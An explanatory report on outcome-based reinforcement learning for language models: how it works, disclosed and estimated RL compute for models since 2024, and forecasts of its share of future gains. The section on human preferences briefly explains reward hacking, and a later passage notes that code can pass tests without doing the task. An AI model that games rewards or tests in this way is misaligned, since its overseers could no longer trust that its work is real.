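# Forecasts of how much frontier AI capability will come from outcome-based reinforcement learning

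## How models learn from text and from outcomes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. Developers now train models in two main ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. In outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises, and the training program adjusts the parameters according to whether each attempt succeeded. Pretraining used almost all of the computing power for training until late 2024, but developers have since moved a growing share to RL. Some forecasters expect RL to supply most of the coming gains in ability. Others think it has already produced its easiest gains, or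 that new ability still comes mainly from better prediction of text.

### Learning from text

Pretraining starts with a corpus of text. The corpus for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, contained 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training program feeds the model a stretch of text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the program checks the probability of the token that actually came next. A low probability means a large error. The program then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next stretch.

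The error has a standard formula, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $N$ for the number of tokens, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ for everything before it. The term $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

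Developers track the same average on text kept out of training and call it log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 2.7 tokens, and GPT-4 among 2.5. Despite this small difference, Pachocki credits GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation and GPT-4 with productive step-by-step reasoning.

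A model learns skills from text because they help it predict that text. For example, a model that can add is better at predicting a corpus full of arithmetic. The loss does not measure truth or usefulness. This training produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever way seems likely. Given a maths question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exercise sheet.

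### Learning from outcomes

Pretraining teaches a network to approximate a fixed outside dataset, while RL trains the same network on its own output. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) starts from this contrast. In each round of RL, the training program draws a task and has the model attempt it several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens with some randomness. An automatic checker scores each rollout 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. It can compare a maths answer with a key or run a suite of tests on code. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful rollouts likelier and those in failed rollouts less likely, and the next round uses the adjusted model. The task, the checker and any software the model acts in together make up an RL environment.

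The procedure tries to raise the model's average score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} q(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is a task, $q(x)$ is the chance that the program draws it, $y$ is a rollout, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the model produces it, and $r(x,y)$ is the checker's score. The network $\pi_\theta$, which RL researchers call the policy, is the same as $p_\theta$ above. The method for raising $J$, the policy gradient, goes back to work by Williams in 1992, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes using it with checkable rewards as the standard way to train a model further after pretraining.

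A pass or a fail is not a smooth function of the parameters, so nobody can differentiate it directly. The way round this is to differentiate the probability of each rollout. The formula for $J$ adds up probability times reward over all possible rollouts, and the slope of a probability equals that probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of $J$ is therefore again an average over rollouts, which the program can estimate by sampling a few. For one task and $G$ sampled rollouts, the estimate reads:

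$$\text{slope of } J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

$T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. The part that begins with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The advantage, $A_i$, scales that change, and a negative value reverses it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the simplest version, REINFORCE, in which the advantage is the final reward and is the same for every token.

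If every $A_i$ is 1 and a page from a book replaces the rollout, this becomes the pretraining update, up to a scaling factor. So the two methods change the parameters in the same way, but they differ in who wrote the text and how much weight it gets. Pretraining also provides more feedback per page, because it scores the prediction of every token, whereas a rollout of 30,000 tokens gets a single score.

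DeepSeek used a refinement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades each rollout against the others on the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model from its previous version. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million rollouts.

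### One coding task, eight rollouts

For example, a model might be asked to write a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings. A checker runs six tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if all six pass and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts. Three sort the bookings by start time before merging them, and pass. The other five merge the bookings in the order they arrive, and fail. One of these five passes five of the six tests but still scores 0.

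The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each failing one has −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token in the three passing rollouts and lowers that of every token in the other five. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in a primer on reasoning models that DeepSeek's method rewards the model for the right answer and gives no credit for sound intermediate steps. If a passing rollout contains a muddled paragraph, the update makes that paragraph more likely too. This effect averages out only over many tasks, because muddled paragraphs appear in failing rollouts as well.

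The size of the effect is easy to calculate if success depends on one early token, the one that begins "sort first". The model picks that token with probability 0.375, which is −0.51 in log-odds. The push on the log-odds, averaged over the eight rollouts, is 0.48. A step size of 0.5 therefore raises the log-odds by 0.24 to −0.27, a probability of 0.43, and the next eight rollouts should produce about 3.5 passes instead of 3. A real run makes far smaller changes, spread over billions of parameters, and repeats them for thousands of steps.

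If the task is instead so hard that all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will succeed at least once in eight rollouts only 0.8% of the time. The model also learns nothing when all eight rollouts pass, so RL needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

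### Worked solutions and human preferences

Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked solutions with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The model learns to imitate these solutions, whether or not it could have found them itself. DeepSeek-AI skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it believed that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model should learn.

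Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks closer to outcome-based RL because it uses the same kind of update, but its score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. DeepSeek used reward models for general conversation when it built the full R1, and trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3. Reward models make mistakes, so the model in training can learn to give answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek cited this risk and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage.

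Rewards from a fixed checker are harder for a model to manipulate. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes them as reliable and as something the model cannot directly manipulate. This is true of an answer key but less clearly true of a test suite, because a program can pass the tests without doing the task they are meant to check.

In practice, learning from text and learning from outcomes overlap. Developers reuse successful rollouts as worked solutions for training other models. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its larger one, and Epoch AI expects reasoning traces to improve non-reasoning models too. The smaller models learn by imitation what RL selected in the larger one. Pretraining data can also include other models' output. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3's corpus contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation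 from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that it is too coarse to equate supervised fine-tuning with imitation and RL with discovery, and these cases support their objection.

### Compute, capability and planning

People debating how much RL matters tend to conflate its share of compute, its share of the gain in capability, and its influence on how a model plans. These can differ widely.

RL's share of compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses for RL, divided by the total it uses to train the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That is about 3.6% of the two combined, and developers have since raised RL's share much higher.

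RL's share of capability gain means how much worse the finished model would be without RL. During those 100,000 hours, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Less than 4% of the compute thus produced four-fifths of the final score on that test. It would presumably have added very little on a geography test, so the share depends on the test.

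People also interpret the same measurements differently. Pachocki regards pretraining as the step that creates ability and RL as one of several ways to draw it out (elicitation), though he grants that step-by-step reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering log-perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same graph. Log-perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he credits OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, so even on his reading RL accounts for only part of that progress.

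The question about planning concerns how a model thinks, regardless of its score. Suppose a model writes tests before it writes code. It may do so because programmers in its corpus did, which is imitation-derived planning, or because rollouts that began with tests earned more reward, which is consequence-derived planning. On an ordinary task, nobody could tell the two apart from the output. The outputs would differ where the rewarded habit differs from the human one. Both sources can also contribute to the same behavior. R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" in the middle of its reasoning jumped during RL, as it learned to go back over its own steps. People often write down second thoughts, so the text already contained examples of this behavior, and reward made it frequent.

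A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* accepts that nearly all the information in a model comes from pretraining, but suggests that the little that RL adds may go into general reasoning, goals and dispositions, where a few bits could matter more than a great many facts. This is a conjecture, but the possibility is enough to show that a small RL share of compute or information would not prove that a model plans as people do.

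### Why the contributions do not add up

RL on a language model has to start from a base model, whereas some game-playing programs, such as AlphaZero, became strong through self-play alone. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model has an enormous range of possible outputs, and that an untrained one would almost never earn a reward on practically any task. DeepSeek-AI's account of R1-Zero fits this. V3's corpus contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select and improve.

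Shen and colleagues measured the dependence in chess, where models are small enough to train many times over. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they found that the results followed a joint law:

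$$R = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the rate at which the model solves puzzles in a single try. $N$ is its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $L_{\text{pt}}$ the pretraining loss, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The function $f$ gives the score at that reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Both functions depend on pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL (rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest reference amount), and models with more pretraining tokens improved faster under RL (correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the token count).

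The law describes the early part of the RL curve, where scores are still rising, and fails when a model's score nears the test's maximum. It is unknown whether the law holds at the scale of commercial models. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text, stopping pretraining at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, the versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster. Khatri and colleagues, using a single RL recipe, also found that a larger model reached a higher level than a smaller one.

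In a hypothetical example, a briefly pretrained model scores 20% and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while a longer-pretrained one scores 30% and gains 8. A hundredfold increase in RL compute takes the first to 30% and the second to 46%. Longer pretraining alone adds 10 points and RL alone adds 10, but together they add 26. The extra 6 points come from the product of $g$ and RL compute, which is the sense in which the contributions multiply. RL's share of the 26 points is therefore 16 if measured on the longer-pretrained model and 10 if measured on the briefly pretrained one.

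## How much computing power has gone into reinforcement learning since 2024

Most developers publish little about the computing power they use for RL. Developers have disclosed some figures themselves. Outsiders have estimated others from published details such as the number of training steps, or inferred them from a chart or a model's test scores. The best-known outside estimate, for DeepSeek-R1, turned out to be several times too high.

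The figures also come in two units, FLOP and GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and by May 2025 the largest training runs had used more than 10²⁶ of them. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires the chip's utilisation, the fraction of its top speed that the program achieves. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30% utilisation it does about 10¹⁸ in an hour. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and only 5–20% for RL, because RL consists largely of generating rollouts, which uses chips less efficiently. At the middle of both ranges, a GPU-hour of RL does half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, so RL's share looks about twice as large in GPU-hours as in FLOP.

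### OpenAI's tenfold step

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made reasoning models popular. These models learn through outcome-based RL to write out long working before they answer. OpenAI has not said how much compute o1's RL took. Four months after o1, it launched the successor, o3, and showed a graph of scores on the AIME mathematics contest against training compute, on which the final o3 had used ten times as much compute as o1.

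OpenAI's presenters disclosed the tenfold ratio but did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that the axis almost certainly showed RL compute, not total compute. The earliest version of o1 on the graph used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, which a model with so little total training could hardly have done. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with barely any pretraining.

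The absolute amounts are unknown, but evidence from the time suggests they were small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to increase it to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI could not tell whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures described real models. It calculated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times what DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3.

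The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that even o3's RL is widely believed to have used much less compute than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of its pretraining. He gives an example of how RL could grow a lot while adding little to total training compute. If RL went from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3, the total went from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. OpenAI would then have increased RL tenfold by raising its total training compute by 9%.

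### Two figures for DeepSeek

Figures for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning (RL) compute differ widely, at 20% of pretraining compute for R1 and 3.75% for R1-Zero. R1's RL stage was shorter than R1-Zero's, so the difference between the models doesn't explain why R1's figure is higher.

The 20% is an estimate. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculated in early 2025 that R1's RL had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erdil also estimated that the RL had cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek later published its costs in *DeepSeek-R1*. The RL run for R1-Zero used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating the worked solutions for its fine-tuning took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

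DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) finds that figure plausible after checking it against standard formulas. R1-Zero used 3.6% as many hours, and the whole project used 5.3%. The 3.75% from Khatri and colleagues implies about 2.7 million hours for pretraining. At the same $2 an hour, Erdil's $1 million would have bought 500,000 GPU-hours, or 18% of V3's total. Nearly all of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from Erdil's estimate being more than three times too high.

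Even if all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's rollouts had reached 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek set when it tested its models, the run would have generated 174 billion tokens. That is less than a tenth of Erdil's 2 trillion.

At Epoch AI's range of utilisation for RL, 147,000 GPU-hours come to between 3 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1–4% of V3's pretraining, compared with about 5% when measured in GPU-hours. These are the best current figures for R1, and they change the starting point for projections, several of which took R1 as a guide to how much RL the leading models had received.

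### Small RL runs on borrowed reasoning

Nvidia disclosed that the RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with 253 billion parameters, took 140,000 H100-hours, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia derived the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

Nvidia and DeepSeek thus used almost the same amount of chip time for RL, but as a share of pretraining compute, DeepSeek's figure was about ten times larger. This is because Meta had used more than ten times as much compute to pretrain Llama, Nvidia's base model, as DeepSeek had used for V3. The percentage depends as much on the size of the base model as on the compute used for RL.

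Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning received far less RL. Its technical report describes 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, a guess based on one of the report's graphs, and got about 460 million tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on them would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining. The estimate could be off severalfold if the guess about rollout length is wrong, but the run would still be tiny compared with pretraining.

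Both models scored well, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's results were comparable to those of o1 and R1. However, both had first learned by imitating the output of other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's, so other companies had already done much of the RL behind these skills. A model's test scores therefore don't show how much RL compute it needed, and a low RL compute figure for a model trained this way is weak evidence of how much RL contributed to it.

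### Grok 4 and the rest of 2025

In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a video that included a chart of pretraining and RL compute. Ord reads the chart as showing that the two had become about equal. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the increase from o1 to o3, which they put at more than tenfold.

xAI's chart is the only public evidence from a developer of leading closed models that it used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and the evidence is weak. xAI does not seem to have published the numbers behind the chart, so outsiders can't check whether the bars show FLOP or chip time. If they show chip time, and RL ran at half the utilisation of pretraining, then RL accounted for a third of the total FLOP rather than half. The chart was also part of a product launch, where a large amount of RL was a selling point. Still, xAI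 trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and even a third would be many times the share in any earlier disclosure.

The amount of RL compute used for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has only been inferred. Ord noticed that o1 needed about three times as many tokens per task as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two tests, one of programming and one of graduate-level science. Since o3 had used ten times as much RL compute as o1, he concluded that GPT-5 had probably used ten times as much as o3. But better training data, a better algorithm or a better base model could have produced the same reduction in tokens, so a tenfold increase is little more than a possibility.

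The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of OpenAI's gains came from post-training and RL compute alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is right, pretraining compute stayed fixed while RL compute grew, and RL's share rose with every release. Ord judged in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not yet using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were close.

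### Disclosures since late 2025

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that DeepSeek's post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, roughly twice the share for R1. The company describes this as a large amount for an openly released model and says that too little post-training compute is one reason such models trailed closed ones. The figure covers all post-training, including the distillation step described next, so the share for RL alone is somewhat lower.

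DeepSeek's method also shows how RL compute can multiply before the final run begins. The company first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, each with large-scale RL. The final model learned by imitating worked examples that the specialists generated, then went through thousands more steps of RL. DeepSeek built over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train tool use.

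The most specific figures of 2026 seem to come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) states that the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining that model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, the compute used for RL rose within a few months from at least 5% of the pretraining compute for Composer 1 to more than 100% for Composer 1.5.

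Without knowing which base model Cursor used for Composer, outsiders can't tell how much compute "more than pretraining" amounts to. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read weblog about AI, noted in October 2025 that a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether Composer was built on an existing open model. Even with a budget far below those of OpenAI or Google, a company that starts from a fairly small model can use more compute for reinforcement learning than went into pretraining.

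Cursor disclosed that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", nearly six times the 15% that went into Moonshot's earlier work. But the 85% is an upper limit on RL's share, because Cursor began training its previous model, also built on Kimi K2.5, with further pretraining, and the company does not report compute for pretraining and RL separately.

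OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published an RL compute figure for any model they released in 2026, so outsiders have to guess. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to design AI hardware at Google, guessed that a developer would spend about a third of a model's compute on pretraining, a third on RL and a third on serving users. He reasoned that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. He said he had no inside information. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in MatX, suggested that training might take half and serving users the other half. Both splits give RL and pretraining equal shares because of the rule of thumb. A developer would have good reason to depart from that rule if RL returned much less per unit of compute than pretraining.

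| Model | Date | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | About 5% of chip time | Disclosed |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 10 times o1's | Unknown, probably well below 100% | Ratio disclosed; that it means RL is inferred |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Spring 2025 | 140,000 GPU-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
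| Phi-4-reasoning | Spring 2025 | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | No number | About equal | Disclosed as a chart |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Perhaps 10 times o3's | Unknown | Inferred by Ord |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | No number | Over 10%, all post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | Feb 2026 | 20 times Composer 1's | Over 100%, all post-training | Disclosed |
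| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | No number | Up to about 570%, including further pretraining | Disclosed |

### Epoch AI's catch-up projection

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would match the compute of the largest total training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. Developers could scale up RL quickly only while it was a small part of their spending, because a tenfold increase in a small part hardly changes the total.

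The time to catch up depends on the size of the gap and the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose RL grows tenfold every four months. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, it gains 1/4 of an order of magnitude a month. Fourfold growth a year gains 0.05 a month, since log₁₀ 4 is 0.60 and a twelfth of that is 0.05. If $G$ is the factor by which RL starts behind, the number of months to close the gap is:

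$$m = \frac{\log_{10} G}{\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{12}\log_{10} 4} \approx \frac{\log_{10} G}{0.20}$$

A hundredfold gap ($\log_{10} G = 2$) would close in ten months, because RL compute would grow about 316-fold in that time and the frontier about 3.2-fold, a ratio of about 100. Epoch AI allowed for a tenfold rise in RL compute every three to five months, so the same gap could take seven to thirteen months to close.

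The revision to DeepSeek's figure changes the starting gap between RL compute and total training compute. Epoch AI placed the RL frontier somewhere near R1, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, against total training compute of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That gap is about 170-fold and would close in eleven months. If R1's RL took only 10²³ FLOP, the gap was a thousandfold and would take fifteen months to close, so RL compute would catch up in the late summer of 2026 instead of the spring. However, Epoch AI pointed out that o1 and o3 may have used much more RL compute than R1, in which case the gap was smaller from the start.

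If xAI's chart is accurate, Epoch AI's projection came true early for xAI, because Grok 4 appeared only two months after Epoch AI published it. Cursor passed the same mark by February 2026, but only relative to its own base model, whereas the projection concerned the industry's largest training runs. DeepSeek's post-training compute was little more than 10% of its pretraining compute in December 2025. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the latest public evidence is Ord's judgement that they were close to parity in October 2025. Some or all of them probably reached parity during 2026, but nobody has published a figure that would confirm or refute this.

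The second half of the projection, the slowdown to about fourfold growth a year, is even harder to check, because no developer of leading models has published a series of RL figures from before and after parity. The reasoning behind it is sound as far as it goes. Ord calculates that a developer at parity needs 5.5 times as much total compute to do ten times as much RL, and no developer can increase its compute that much every four months. The effect on the returns from RL is a separate question, and it is the main reason to think that RL will no longer bring gains for little added compute.

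RL's share of training compute can also fall after catching up with pretraining's, even while the amount of RL compute keeps growing. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Suppose Composer 2.5 used 100 units of compute, with 85 for RL (the upper bound). If the new model uses 1,000 units, split evenly between pretraining and RL, RL compute would rise almost sixfold to 500 units, while its share would drop from 85% to 50%. So a share near half in 2026 or 2027 would not show that developers had lost interest in RL.

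### What the counts leave out

These figures cover only the training run that produced the released model, and developers also use a good deal of compute on other work. Epoch AI expects that developers may have to run many parallel experiments to find which problems, reward models and methods work, so the full cost of a reasoning model could be far greater than that of its main run. Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested its method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips for those tests, and its cost table does not list that work.

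Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study RL methods, including 100,000 for their largest run. Their other experiments therefore used at least three GPU-hours for each one in the largest run. This ratio is a rough guide, and it is probably higher than at a company that already has a recipe it trusts, because the study was designed to compare methods. Failed runs add more compute, and developers almost never report them.

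These estimates also leave out the compute used for grading. Checking an answer against a key takes almost no compute, but many tasks have no answer key. For general questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a second language model to read each answer and grade it against a list of criteria written for that prompt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) proposes that researchers report total FLOP and how it is divided between generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating the results. The total alone doesn't show how the compute was used. With a fixed budget, for example, a larger model uses more compute per token and so gets fewer rollouts or updates.

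FLOP counts also omit the ordinary processors that run the environments. When a model learns to write software, each rollout needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can edit files and run tests. Willison quotes Cursor as saying that training Composer required hundreds of thousands of these sandboxes at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the same purpose. The sandboxes mostly do not run on AI chips, so a developer could spend heavily on them without adding to its reported GPU-hours. GPU counts therefore understate the cost of RL more for programming and other tool-using tasks than for mathematics.

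Training a model and serving it have started to overlap. Cursor releases versions of Composer to its customers, uses their reactions as a reward signal, and ships an improved version several times a day. A customer's request is then both a paid service and a rollout. Cursor could count the compute as either training or serving, and a published RL share would depend on that choice even though the chips did the same work.

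## The case that reinforcement learning will supply most future gains

SemiAnalysis has made this case most bluntly. In June 2025 Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that RL "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). They expected developers to spend more on it than the billions already going into pretraining. By January 2026 SemiAnalysis considered the thesis confirmed and attributed major capability gains to increased RL compute. The case also draws on people at the AI companies, who are more guarded. Dario Amodei says that RL scales in the same way as pretraining, a weaker claim than that RL will overtake it, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI regards pretraining as the step that creates ability.

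### A low starting point

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argues from scaling laws, under which test scores tend to rise by equal steps each time a developer multiplies its training budget by the same factor. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Early gains therefore cost much less than later ones. Pretraining budgets were already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Spending on RL was still low, so Amodei thought that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Reaching $1 billion would take three more tenfold increases.

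A simple sum shows what the low start does for RL's share of the gains:

$$\Delta S \approx b_{\text{RL}}\log_{10}k_{\text{RL}} + b_{\text{pre}}\log_{10}k_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the total gain in score, each $k$ is the factor by which the developer multiplies that kind of compute, and each $b$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase brings. Suppose RL compute grows 1,000-fold while pretraining compute grows tenfold. The logarithms are 3 and 1, so RL supplies most of the gain even if a tenfold increase in RL brings only half as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Once the two budgets grow at the same pace, that advantage is gone, and RL has to bring more points per tenfold increase than pretraining does. (The sum leaves out the way pretraining and RL strengthen each other.)

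Amodei expected the low start to be temporary. He called the moment a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models, and thought this would end as everyone moved up the curve. Some developers' RL compute has since caught up with their pretraining compute. For the argument to hold in the late 2020s, $b_{\text{RL}}$ must stay roughly constant at budgets thousands of times larger than those that brought the first big gains, and developers must find enough suitable tasks to spend them on.

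Amodei says the first of these conditions has held so far. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic sees "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", on a wide variety of tasks as well as maths contests. He gave no figures. Epoch AI had already found that OpenAI's maths results rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and that DeepSeek's did something close to it. Amodei was not surprised, because in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he had argued that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including compute, plenty of varied data, and an objective that can keep scaling. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal by trial and error is another.

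OpenAI's researchers have expressed similar confidence. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company came to believe it could scale the training of reasoning models in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced its first strong results. In an April 2026 interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he reported "very encouraging signs" about scaling RL in fields where results are harder to check. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, called reasoning one of its biggest bets in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), but insisted that pretraining is not dead. Google DeepMind's staff do not appear to have made a comparable public statement in 2026. Amodei, Pachocki and Chen have seen unpublished results, but they also help run companies that raise money on the promise of further scaling.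 Their agreement is therefore some evidence, but it can't replace published curves.

### Learning past human examples

The best precedent for RL surpassing people comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from playing itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played itself many millions of times, and adjusted its network towards the moves that led to wins. It overtook the strongest existing programs and found new strategies that human players then adopted. Self-play suited these games because the rules define a win exactly and playing more games takes only compute.

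Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expected mathematics to follow a similar course. DeepMind's rapid progress before the Lee Sedol match came from a large increase in compute and surprised most forecasters, and he thought RL on language models was at the same stage in 2025. He gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be able to prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements, with 30 days for each, more reliably than any human mathematician. In April 2026 Pachocki told The Transcript Desk that he had seen a model produce, in about an hour, ideas he would have been proud to have in a week or two. The model was working on unpublished research problems, including one from the field of his doctorate.

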